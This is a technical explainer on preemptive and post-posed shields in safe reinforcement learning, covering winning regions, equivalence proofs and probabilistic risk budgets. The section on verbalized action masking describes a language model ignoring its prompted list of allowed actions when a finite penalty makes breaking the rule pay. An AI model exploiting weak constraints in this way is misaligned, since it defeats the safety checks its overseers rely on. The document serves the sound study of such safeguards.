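# Preemptive and post-posed shields in reinforcement learning: filtering an agent's actions or overwriting them

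## What a shield does and the two places it can stand

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that lets only safe actions reach the environment. A written specification and a model of the environment determine which actions count as safe. A preemptive shield stands before the learning agent and gives it a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield stands after the agent, checks its chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both use the same knowledge about which actions are safe, but the agent learns under different conditions because they apply that knowledge at different times.

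### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as its running example. The state includes the water level, the actions open or close the inflow valve, and the agent should learn to heat the water with as little energy as possible.

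The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent does not know the probabilities in advance, so it has to try actions to find out what they do.

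Learning by trial and error creates the safety problem. An agent that does not yet know what happens when the tank overflows may find out by letting it overflow. A penalty in the reward discourages a repeat, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties do not guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring and acts on the best it knows. Their survey sorts the remedies into changing the reward, adding a separate cost function, and blocking unsafe actions as they arise, which is what shields do.

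### What a shield has to enforce

The designer writes the safety specification separately from the reward. It requires that something bad never happen. More exactly, any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can repair the violation. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues require the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres. They also require the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears it out. Because a rule like the one for the valve covers a sequence of moments rather than a single one, designers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". "The water eventually gets hot" is not a safety specification, because no finite stretch of cold water proves it false.

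A shield must look ahead as well as check whether the specification holds now. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while nothing has yet gone wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose the car is 70 metres from the edge, moving at 20 metres per second, and picks one action per second. Braking lowers its speed by 5 metres per second each second, and accelerating raises it by the same amount. A car at speed $v$ then needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop.

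| Action for the next second | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 52.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | yes |
| Keep speed | 50 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | yes |
| Accelerate | 47.5 m | 25 m/s | 62.5 m | no |

Accelerating breaks no rule during that second, and the car is still well short of the edge when the second ends. The action is unsafe because no later action can save the car. If the car keeps its speed instead, it must brake when it reaches the 50-metre mark, because another second at 20 metres per second would leave 30 metres for a stop that takes 40. A shield for such a car therefore has to take both speed and position into account. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) illustrates this with a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but cannot avoid hitting the wall if it is moving fast.

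### Abstraction, winning region, allowed actions

Looking ahead like this requires a model of what the environment might do next. Shield designers call this model the abstraction, and it can be quite crude. The one for the water tank covers the flow rates (1 to 2 litres per second in when the valve is open, 0 to 1 out) but leaves out the heater, whose energy use is what the agent has to learn. The abstraction must be conservative, which means it has to allow everything the real environment can do, though it may also allow behaviour that never occurs. If the car's brakes deliver anything from 5 to 8 metres per second per second depending on the road, the model has to allow for 5.

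The shield is only as good as this model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vehicle with a vision system. A shield can keep the vehicle out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot make the vision system recognise an obstacle correctly.

Given a specification and an abstraction, the winning region is the set of states from which the agent can satisfy the specification forever, whatever the modelled environment does. The name comes from game theory, because designers treat the problem as a game that the environment wins if it can force a violation. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a delivery drone on a grid, where wind may push the drone diagonally off course. The part of the model they draw includes only moves north and east, and in one cell beside a building, the wind can push the drone into the wall on either move. That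 cell is outside the winning region, even though a drone in it has not hit anything.

An action is allowed in a state if it keeps the system inside the winning region under every response possible in the model. Every state in the region has at least one allowed action, so an agent that starts inside and executes only allowed actions never leaves, provided the model is right. In the water tank, opening the valve is not allowed above 93 litres. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to the forbidden 100.

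In environments where nobody can rule out every accident, a shield can instead limit the risk of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that computes this risk as the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. The library treats an action as safe if its risk does not exceed a threshold the user sets.

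### One time step, twice

In the earlier example of the car at 70 metres, the allowed actions are braking and keeping speed. One time step under a preemptive shield runs as follows.

1. The environment sends its state to the agent and the safety-relevant part of it to the shield.
2. The shield sends the agent the list "brake, keep speed".
3. The agent picks one of the two and sends it to the environment.
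4. The environment carries out the action and returns the new state and the reward to the agent. The shield also receives the action, because what is safe next may depend on it, as with a valve that has to stay open for three seconds.

Under a post-posed shield the agent makes its choice before the shield does anything.

1. The environment sends its state to the agent and the safety-relevant part of it to the shield.
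2. The agent sends its proposed action to the shield, for instance "accelerate".
3. The shield forwards an allowed action unchanged. "Accelerate" is not allowed, so the shield sends the environment an allowed action in its place, say "keep speed".
4. The environment carries out the executed action and returns the new state and the reward to the agent. In the design of Alshiekh and colleagues the agent also receives the executed action.

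The proposed and executed actions differ only at an intervention, which is a time step at which the shield changes the action. If the agent had proposed braking, the post-posed shield would have had no effect. A preemptive shield never causes this difference, because the agent cannot choose "accelerate". After an intervention, the designer has to decide which action the agent should connect with the reward.

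Alshiekh and colleagues also propose a variant in which the agent sends the post-posed shield a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. This gives the agent more influence over the replacement. The shield is still post-posed because it checks the actions after the agent ranks them.

### Where the two placements come from

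Shields were first proposed outside reinforcement learning, for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects, without delay, any output that would violate a critical property. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, must all be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must all be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

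A component that always showed red to everyone would satisfy all three rules, but no traffic would ever move. Bloem and colleagues therefore added a requirement of minimum interference, under which the shield should deviate from the design only when it has to, and then as little as possible. This requirement carried over to reinforcement learning, where a shield should forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety.

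The 2015 shield was in the position now called post-posed. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, added a position before the agent, and named the two positions preemptive and post-posed. The practice of disabling some of another controller's actions is much older than these names. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* connects shields with supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering whose foundational paper dates from 1987.

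That survey, published in Communications of the ACM, presents the two placements as a trade-off. A shield before the agent lets the learning algorithm choose among the safe actions. It is simple to add if the algorithm has a masked version, which accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, but can be difficult to add otherwise. A shield after the agent is generally easy to add, since it only overwrites actions. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that a naive version can harm learning, because overwriting may slow exploration and break the link between an action and its reward. They suggest choosing a replacement similar to the proposed action, or the next one on the agent's ranking, and crediting the reward to the action the shield chose. These concerns are reasonable, but the survey does not measure them, since both of its demonstrations use a shield before the agent.

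### A warning about names

The survey uses the terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding", which in most of the literature mean preemptive and post-posed shielding. Pranger and Könighofer use them this way, as does *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

Other names describe what happens to the action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three methods:

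- Action masking restricts the agent's choice to the allowed actions, which makes it preemptive.
- Action replacement is post-posed. It substitutes a safe action that need not be close to the proposed one, for example a random allowed action or the output of a failsafe controller.
- Action projection is also post-posed, and substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one under some measure of distance.

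Other sources use the word "shield" more loosely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to masks, rejection and projection. In their lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan classify shields in general as action masking, but they also mention post-posed shields, which do not mask anything.

A group at Aalborg University uses the short names for something else altogether. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a master's thesis, speaks of pre-shielding when the shield is in place while the agent trains, and of post-shielding when someone adds it to an agent that trained without one. That is a difference of time, and it cuts across the difference of position:

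| | Shield present during training | Shield added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Filters the agent's choice | Preemptive; "pre-shielding" in the thesis | Preemptive; "post-shielding" in the thesis |
| Overwrites the agent's choice | Post-posed; "pre-shielding" in the thesis | Post-posed; "post-shielding" in the thesis |

The terminology conflicts in the lower left cell. The thesis illustrates shielding with a component that corrects an action the agent has already chosen, and calls this pre-shielding when it happens during training, though almost everyone else would call the component a post-shield.

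The mix-up is understandable, because a post-posed shield is the natural one to add to a finished agent. It works with a fixed policy, even if the agent has no information about the shield. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, studies post-posed shields specifically for use at deployment, so both meanings apply there.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) report that pre-shielding outperforms post-shielding, but their pre-shielded agents trained with the shield and their post-shielded agents trained without it. They attribute the gap to this difference, since an agent that trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that the shield then contradicts. The result does not show that preemptive shields are better than post-posed ones, because the experiment did not test a post-posed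 shield that was present from the start of training.

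## How both shields are built from one set of safe states

In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, a builder doesn't have to choose between a preemptive and a post-posed shield until the last step, because the earlier steps are the same for both. The builder sets up a game between the agent and its environment and solves it to find the winning region $W$.

### Setting up and solving the game

The game combines two automata, each with finitely many states that summarise what has happened so far. One tracks the specification. For the water tank, it records whether the valve is open or closed and how many more seconds it must stay that way. The other, the abstraction, tracks how the water level can change. A game state $g$ pairs one state from each automaton. In each round, the environment produces an observation $l$, such as the current water level, and the agent responds with an action $a$.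 The next game state is $\delta(g, l, a)$, where $\delta$ is the transition function. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a state that violates the specification.

To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all states that do not violate the specification. It then removes every state in which, for some possible observation, the agent has no action that leads to a remaining state. Each removal can disqualify other states, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The states that remain are $W$. The running time grows with the number of states times the number of actions, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that sets out a general theory of shields. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield from the tank game, which has 602 states, in less than a second.

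The game state must include any past information needed to check the specification, which can make the game much larger. Cano and colleagues analyze this for limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives. Acceleration depends on three consecutive positions, so a shield that limits it must store two past positions and check them against each possible next position. In general, a limit on the $k$-th derivative requires storing $k$ positions, and they prove that for $k \geq 2$ some games cannot be won with fewer. Their direct algorithm takes time proportional to $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$, where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 100 positions and a limit on acceleration, this expression equals a million times the number of actions.

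If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, such as raising the water level while the valve is closed, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Once the abstraction has proved wrong in this way, the shield therefore allows every action. A builder who follows this construction should add an alarm for that case.

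### The two output functions

The preemptive shield returns every action whose successor lies in the winning region:

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) = \{\, a \in A \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}$$

Here $A$ is the set of all actions, and $\lambda$ stands for the output of the shield. The post-posed shield takes the proposed action $a$ as a further input and returns a single action:

$$\begin{aligned} \delta(g, l, a) \in W &: \quad \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a) = a \\ \delta(g, l, a) \notin W &: \quad \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a) = a', \text{ where } \delta(g, l, a') \in W \end{aligned}$$

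The designer may choose any $a'$ that meets the condition, but has to fix it in advance.

Both formulas test a single successor, although the environment may respond to an action in several ways. The response appears as the next observation, and $W$ contains only states from which the agent can stay safe whichever observation comes next. The test therefore covers every response in the model.

A shield also has to keep its own copy of $g$ up to date, and here the two differ:

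| | Preemptive | Post-posed |
|---|---|---|
| Input before the output | Observation | Observation and proposed action |
| Output | Set of allowed actions | One action |
| Next state of the shield | $\delta(g, l, a)$, where $a$ is the agent's choice from the list | $\delta(g, l, \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a))$ |

The preemptive shield can and must compute its list from $g$ and $l$ alone, because the agent cannot choose until it has the list. If the list contains both "open" and "close", the valve may be in either position a second later, with different obligations in each case. The shield therefore needs the agent's choice before it can move to its next state. In software, this means two calls per time step, one to fetch the list and one to report the choice. Without the second call, the shield keeps computing lists for an outdated state.

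*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) includes this order of events in its definitions. A preemptive shield's list of allowed actions must not depend on what the agent or the environment does in the current step. A post-posed shield's output may depend on the agent's action, but not on the environment's response to it.

The post-posed shield already has the proposed action when it computes its output, so it needs only one call. It must update its state using the executed action, because that action changed the environment.

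### The water tank, litre by litre

With the flow rates given earlier, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is closed. Waga and colleagues model a close variant of this tank in whole litres, which simplifies the arithmetic and makes the safe levels 1 to 99.

A change of the valve commits it for three seconds. One second after the change, two remain, and the level must leave enough room for the worst that can happen in them. Working backwards from this gives the winning region:

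| Valve | Seconds it must still stay that way | Worst change in that time | Levels in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | +4 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | +2 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 0 | none, it can close now | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 0 | none, it can open now | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | −1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | −2 | 3 to 99 |

Only nine combinations of valve condition and safe level fall outside $W$, and they determine both thresholds. Opening the valve at level $x$ can raise the tank to $x + 2$ with two seconds still to run. That level must not exceed 95, so $x$ can be at most 93. From 93 litres the tank reaches 99 at worst. Closing the valve at level $x$ can lower the tank to $x - 1$ with two seconds still to run. That level must be at least 3, so $x$ must be at least 4. From 4 litres the tank falls to 1 at worst, and from 3 it could run dry. The margin is twice as wide at the top because the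 tank can fill twice as fast as it can empty.

Now suppose the level is 95, the valve is closed and free to change, and the agent would choose to open it. The preemptive shield computes its list of allowed actions before the agent chooses. Opening could lead to 95, 96 or 97 litres with two seconds to run, and 96 and 97 are outside $W$. The list therefore contains only "close", which here means keeping the valve closed, and the agent has to pick it. The post-posed shield receives the proposed action "open", runs the same test and sends "close", the only other action, to the environment, so the valve stays closed under either shield.

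The allowed actions depend on the valve's state as well as the water level. If the valve had already been open at 95 litres and free to change, both actions would have been allowed, since one more second of inflow brings the level to 97 at most and the valve can then close.

Suppose a faulty post-posed shield updates its record using the agent's proposed action instead of the replacement. It replaces "open" with "close", but records that the valve is open and must stay open for two more seconds. If nothing flows out, the level is still 95 litres, which the table permits for that record. The shield therefore allows only "open" for the next two seconds, after which the tank may hold 99 litres. The valve must then close to prevent an overflow, but closing it would break the three-second rule because it has really been open for only two seconds, which leaves no safe action.

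### Minimal interference

A minimally interfering shield forbids or replaces an action only if executing it would make it impossible to guarantee the specification. Both output functions meet this condition because they reject an action only if its successor lies outside $W$, where the modelled environment can force a violation whatever the agent does.

A shield forbids an action if the environment could then force a violation, even though the real environment is not an opponent and may never make the damaging move. Alshiekh and colleagues justify this with a proof, which they spell out for preemptive shields. Suppose the shield forbids an action after some history. They construct a second environment that fits both the abstraction and the history, and in which every response that the abstraction permits has positive probability. Because the specification is a safety specification, the environment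 can force a violation in finitely many steps. Each step has positive probability, so the whole sequence does too, and no later choice by the agent can reduce the risk to zero. Nothing observed so far distinguishes this environment from the real one, so a shield that has to work in every environment that fits the abstraction must forbid the action.

The result depends on how the abstraction models the environment. If a tank's outflow were always 1 litre per second, the level could rise by at most 1 litre per second, and opening the valve at 94 litres would bring it to at most 97. The shield would still forbid opening the valve, because its model allows an outflow of zero. If a shield seems too strict, the builder should look for the cause in the model, since moving the shield to the other side of the agent does not change $W$.

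*Towards Responsible AI* proves that there is only one minimally interfering preemptive shield for a given game. Two minimally interfering post-posed shields must intervene on the same actions, but they may choose different replacements. In a state with three allowed and two unsafe actions, the designer can assign the replacements in nine ways, all equally minimal. The criterion measures how often a shield intervenes but not the loss from each intervention, so it doesn't help the designer choose $a'$.

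The thesis also shows that minimal interference depends on having a safety specification. A minimally interfering shield always exists for a safety game that the agent can win, but none exists for the rule that the agent must open the valve at least once, at any time. A shield has to enforce this rule at some point, say after 100 seconds. But an agent that would have opened the valve after 101 seconds was going to obey the rule anyway, so the intervention was unnecessary. Any later deadline has the same flaw.

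### Deriving one shield from the other

A builder who has the preemptive shield can get a post-posed one almost for free. As Waga and colleagues point out, it is enough to take one action from the preemptive list, and preferably the agent's own if it is there:

$$\lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) \\ \text{some member of } \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

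The second line always has an action to pick, because every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action. Preferring the agent's own action keeps interference minimal. A shield that always executed the first entry on the list would be just as safe, but it would also overwrite safe choices. Cano and colleagues give the same derivation and conclude that the two shields are the same in terms of synthesis. Consistent with this, Alshiekh and colleagues generated each shield in two seconds for a simulated car that must not hit a wall. A post-posed shield also needs a table of replacements. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) makes this a separate step, in which the designer defines a concrete safe action for every unsafe one.

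A preemptive shield needs extra work if the system runs on continuous clocks instead of fixed time steps, because its list of allowed actions can change while the agent waits. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) handles this by computing one list for each range of clock values and sending the agent the new list when the clock enters the next range.

The builder can also derive a preemptive shield from a minimally interfering post-posed shield by submitting every action in turn, without letting the shield update its state. The actions that the shield returns unchanged are exactly the allowed ones.

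This fails if the shield rests on a fallback controller that gives one safe action per state and no information about the other actions. *Towards Responsible AI* describes how to turn any safe policy into a shield. The preemptive version lists the actions the policy might take, and the post-posed version replaces any action not on that list. Both versions are safe, but if the fallback always takes the same action in a given state, the list has only one entry.

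A fallback for the tank might open the valve below 40 litres, close it above 60, leave it alone in between and respect the three-second rule. At 70 litres, when the valve is free to change, the winning region allows both actions, but the fallback's list contains only "close". The agent was supposed to learn which water levels save energy, but this list leaves it no choice of action.

The builder also needs a way to test actions that the fallback would not take. If the builder can work out the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe forever, an action is acceptable whenever all its possible outcomes lie in that set. Testing each action this way produces a usable list. For the tank, the list includes every action that the winning region allows, because this fallback can keep the tank safe from every state in $W$. With a less capable fallback, the shield would forbid some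 of those actions.

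## Whether the two placements give the same safety guarantee

If a preemptive and a post-posed shield come from the same winning region $W$, the same runs can occur under both, and none of those runs violates the specification. In that sense the two placements are equally safe. However, the preemptive shield also depends on the agent's software choosing only from the list of allowed actions, while the post-posed shield does not. If the shields allow a small risk, the same agent can be in more danger under one placement than under the other.

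### The proof

A trace records the observations and executed actions of a run: $l_0, a_0, l_1, a_1, \dots$ Both shields start in the same game state $g_0$, which lies in $W$, and both use the executed action to find the next one, $g_{i+1} = \delta(g_i, l_i, a_i)$. Call a trace valid if all its game states lie in $W$. Over all possible agents, each shield lets exactly the valid traces occur:

1. Under the preemptive shield, the agent takes $a_i$ from the list $\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g_i, l_i)$. Every action on that list leads to a state in $W$, so the trace is valid.
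2. Under the post-posed shield, the executed action is $\lambda_{\text{post}}(g_i, l_i, a)$ for some proposed action $a$. Both lines of the definition return an action that leads to a state in $W$, so the trace is valid.
3. Now take any valid trace and an agent that chooses exactly its actions. Each of them is on the preemptive list, and the post-posed shield forwards each of them unchanged. If the environment can produce the observations, the trace can therefore occur under both shields.

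The first two steps establish safety. The third shows that neither shield rules out more behaviour than the other, and it holds only because the post-posed shield does not change allowed actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness for preemptive shields and remark that the reasoning for post-posed ones is similar. The arguments differ in step 2, which for post-posed shields depends on the replacement action.

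A builder can easily invalidate that step by using a fixed replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer mention a fixed action, such as braking or doing nothing, as a simple choice, but it is safe only if it is allowed in every state where the shield might intervene. A shield for the water tank that always substitutes "close" would prevent overflows. But when the valve is closed and the tank holds 1 litre, "open" is the only allowed action, and the shield would let the tank run dry.

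The proof compares which traces are possible, not how often each occurs. If the agent driving the car at 70 metres strongly prefers to accelerate, the car might mostly brake under one shield and mostly keep its speed under the other. This difference changes the reward and what the agent learns, but it cannot cause a violation, because every valid trace is safe.

### Conditions that both shields share

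The guarantee has five conditions that do not depend on the placement. Each can fail in the water tank:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The abstraction covers everything the environment can do | A worn valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2. Opening it at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. |
| The run starts inside $W$ | An operator switches the shield on at 98 litres, when the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The tank can reach 102. |
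| The list is never empty | A separate energy-saving filter removes "close" while the water is cold. At 95 litres, with the valve closed, "close" was the only entry. |
| The shield observes the state correctly | The sensor reads 2 litres low. At a true level of 95, the shield allows "open", and the tank can reach 101. |
| The shield stays active in training and deployment | Someone removes the shield after training, and the agent opens the valve at 95 litres. |

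For a shield computed from $W$, the third condition follows from the first two, so it matters mainly when someone combines the shield with other filters. If the list is empty, a preemptive agent has no action to choose and a post-posed shield has no replacement to use. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy library then lists the actions with the lowest risk. A post-posed shield can take its replacement from the same list, whereas a fixed replacement might be more dangerous than the action it overwrites.

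### Whether the agent uses the list

Alshiekh and colleagues define the traces of a preemptive shield as those in which every action comes from the shield's list of safe actions. Step 1 of the proof relies on this definition, so the proof does not cover an agent that ignores the list.

In TempestPy, the component for preemptive shielding passes the list of allowed actions to the training algorithm as a mask and relies on the algorithm to apply it. A correct preemptive shield can therefore still fail because of a fault elsewhere, for instance in an exploration routine that draws random actions from the full set. An auditor has to check the agent's code as well as the shield.

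A post-posed shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, but the shield has to be the last component before the environment. If a later program smooths or delays the commands, the environment receives a different action from the one the shield checked. The builder must either move the shield behind that program or include the program's effects in the shield's abstraction of the environment.

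Adding a safeguard to a preemptive shield takes little extra work, because the shield already has to receive the agent's choice to update its own state. If the software reports the choice before executing it, the shield can check whether it is on the list of allowed actions and substitute an allowed action if it is not. This puts a post-posed shield behind the preemptive one, so the guarantee no longer depends on the agent's code. The second shield never intervenes while that code works properly.

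### A list the agent is only told about

With language models, a designer can also put the list of allowed actions in the prompt and leave it to the model to comply. *VAM* (short for "verbalized action masking"; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that learns chess by reinforcement learning. Each prompt describes the position and lists the allowed moves, and a program reads the chosen move from the model's answer. The method does not prevent the model from writing other moves, but if the answer contains an unlisted move or no readable move, the model receives a fixed penalty and the run ends.

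Zhang and colleagues use the list for exploration, not safety. In each round, the model produces several answers for the same position. If none contains the move that a chess program rates highest, the list in the next prompt leaves out the moves the model has already tried. A legal move can therefore be missing from the list, and choosing it does no harm outside the training run.

Penalizing an agent for leaving the list of allowed actions would be a much weaker safety measure than a mask in code. Zhang and colleagues note that their mask becomes a hard constraint only as the penalty goes to infinity. With a finite penalty, leaving the list can be the best choice. If the penalty is 1 and every listed action leads to an expected loss of 5, the agent does better by breaking the rule and ending the run. An agent without this incentive may still make mistakes. If a trained model leaves the list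 once in every 1,000 choices on average, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 choices. A mask in code keeps this probability at zero from the first step of training, before the model has learned anything.

Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that language models do not follow such instructions reliably. In the LLM CHESS benchmark, failures to follow instructions or use tools correctly were a major cause of breakdowns, along with illegal moves.

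In the chess setup, the program checks each move before playing it. If a move is not on the list, the program doesn't play it and can end the run. Ending the run is not an option for a car moving at 20 metres per second, because the car keeps moving when the software stops. To turn a list in a prompt into a shield for such a system, the builder would have to add code that replaces the forbidden action, which is a post-posed shield.

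### Shields that allow some risk

If every action carries some risk of an accident, the winning region may be empty. Designers then use probabilistic shields, such as those of TempestPy, which apply the same risk threshold in every state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Write $\text{risk}(s, a)$ for the risk of action $a$ in state $s$, which, as in TempestPy, assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. With a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, their shield allows $a$ if

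$$\kappa \cdot \text{risk}(s, a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s, a')$$

If the safest action has a risk of 2 percent and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4 percent. At $\kappa = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\kappa = 0$ it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the list of allowed actions is never empty.

This is a preemptive shield, since it returns a set of allowed actions and blocks the rest. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield doesn't change the lowest achievable probability of a violation. An agent under the shield can therefore still act as safely as possible, but the theorem doesn't limit the risk if the agent acts otherwise. In their experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents had fewer violations than unshielded ones. The same group's conference paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic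 Shields* (2020), also describes a shield that restricts which actions the agent can take.

When allowed actions carry risk, safety depends on how often the agent takes each one. Suppose a robot has to cross a frozen stream. It can take a bridge with no risk, walk over the ice with a 1 percent risk, or run over the ice with a 5 percent risk. The shield allows risks of up to 1 percent, so it rules out running. The agent's policy chooses the bridge 10 percent of the time, walking 30 percent and running 60 percent. The preemptive shield in this example removes running and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion.

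| Shield | Bridge | Walk | Risk per crossing | Risk over 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | 25% | 75% | 0.75% | 53% |
| Post-posed, replaces running with the bridge | 70% | 30% | 0.30% | 26% |
| Post-posed, replaces running with walking | 10% | 90% | 0.90% | 60% |

All three shields use the same model, threshold and policy. Walking is the allowed action most like running, so a rule that picks the most similar replacement gives the highest risk here.

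The difference comes from the replacement rule, and a builder can remove it by changing that rule. If the post-posed shield picks a replacement from the allowed actions in proportion to the agent's own probabilities, walking gets its original 30 percent plus three quarters of the 60 percent the agent gave to running, for a total of 75 percent, the same as under the preemptive shield.

### Risk that adds up

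The table also shows that a 1 percent threshold for each action does not keep the risk of a whole run near 1 percent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three states in a row. In the first two, the agent chooses between a careful action, harmless in itself, and a risky one, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. In the third, an accident happens with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

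Suppose the risk of the whole run must not exceed 0.2. In either of the first two states, the risky action has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, because the calculation assumes the agent acts carefully afterwards. A threshold of 0.2 per action therefore allows the risky action both times, and so does the rule of Jansen and colleagues with $\kappa = 0.5$. An agent that takes both risky actions has an accident with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

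Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold. The shields do this for each action's computed risk but, as the example shows, not for the risk over the whole run. If the property covers only the next 15 steps, as in one of their code samples, the calculation also omits all later risk. In their experiment with slippery tiles next to lava, preemptive shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 prevented all but a small number of accidents during training.

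A shield that limits risk over the whole run must track the risk the agent has already taken. In the example, the second risky action is acceptable after a careful first step, for a total risk of 0.19, but not after a risky one. Heck and colleagues show that when the permitted probability of a violation is zero, as with a shield built from $W$, a shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which no shield can do both, even with memory.

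The proof uses an environment in which chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one, and a policy counts as safe if its probability of failure is at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is therefore safe, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only one of the states in any single run. It fails to stop the unsafe policy if it allows the fatal action in both states, but if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with the safe policy that takes it only there.

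The result applies to both placements, because Heck and colleagues also show how to convert either kind of shield into the other. They propose post-posed shields that handle the dilemma in different ways. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the parts the run did not reach. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the two-state example it allows both fatal actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those parts and keeps every policy within the limit. In their experiments, it allowed no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

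Heck and colleagues also construct less restrictive shields from logs of past behaviour. They add one observed choice at a time and keep it only if the shield as a whole remains safe. A system can extend its shield this way while it is running, but it must wait until an episode ends to use the extended shield. They prove that updating after every step can allow unsafe policies, even though each version of the shield is safe.

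### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a preemptive shield to limit the risk of the whole run. They attach a budget to the state, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still use up. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action $a$ and a budget $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$. If the current budget is $q$, the shield requires

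$$\sum_{a} x_a \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s') \, \alpha(s') \le q$$

where $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The average budget after the step must not exceed the budget before it. No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from there, and an accident counts as a budget of 1.

In the three-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If its first step is risky, at most 0.111 remains for the second state, since $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.111$ is about 0.2. The risky action there would need 0.19, so the agent cannot choose it outright, but it can choose it with a probability of up to about 12 percent and act carefully otherwise. At the maximum probability, the total risk is exactly 0.2. If the first step is careful, the whole budget is still available in the second state, and the agent may take the risky action there every time.

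Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that obeys these rules and bases its choice only on the current state and budget stays within the limit for the whole run. The theorem requires known probabilities for everything relevant to safety and an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches this risk from below, so stopping it early underestimates the risk. They therefore use variants that give an upper bound.

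In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend the method to environments with unknown probabilities. They estimate an interval for each probability from samples and apply the budget rule to the worst case within the intervals. The guarantee then no longer requires a correct model, but it holds only with a chosen level of confidence, 95 percent in their experiments. The builder must still either know which outcomes can occur or assume a minimum probability for each, because an outcome that never appears in the samples may still be possible.

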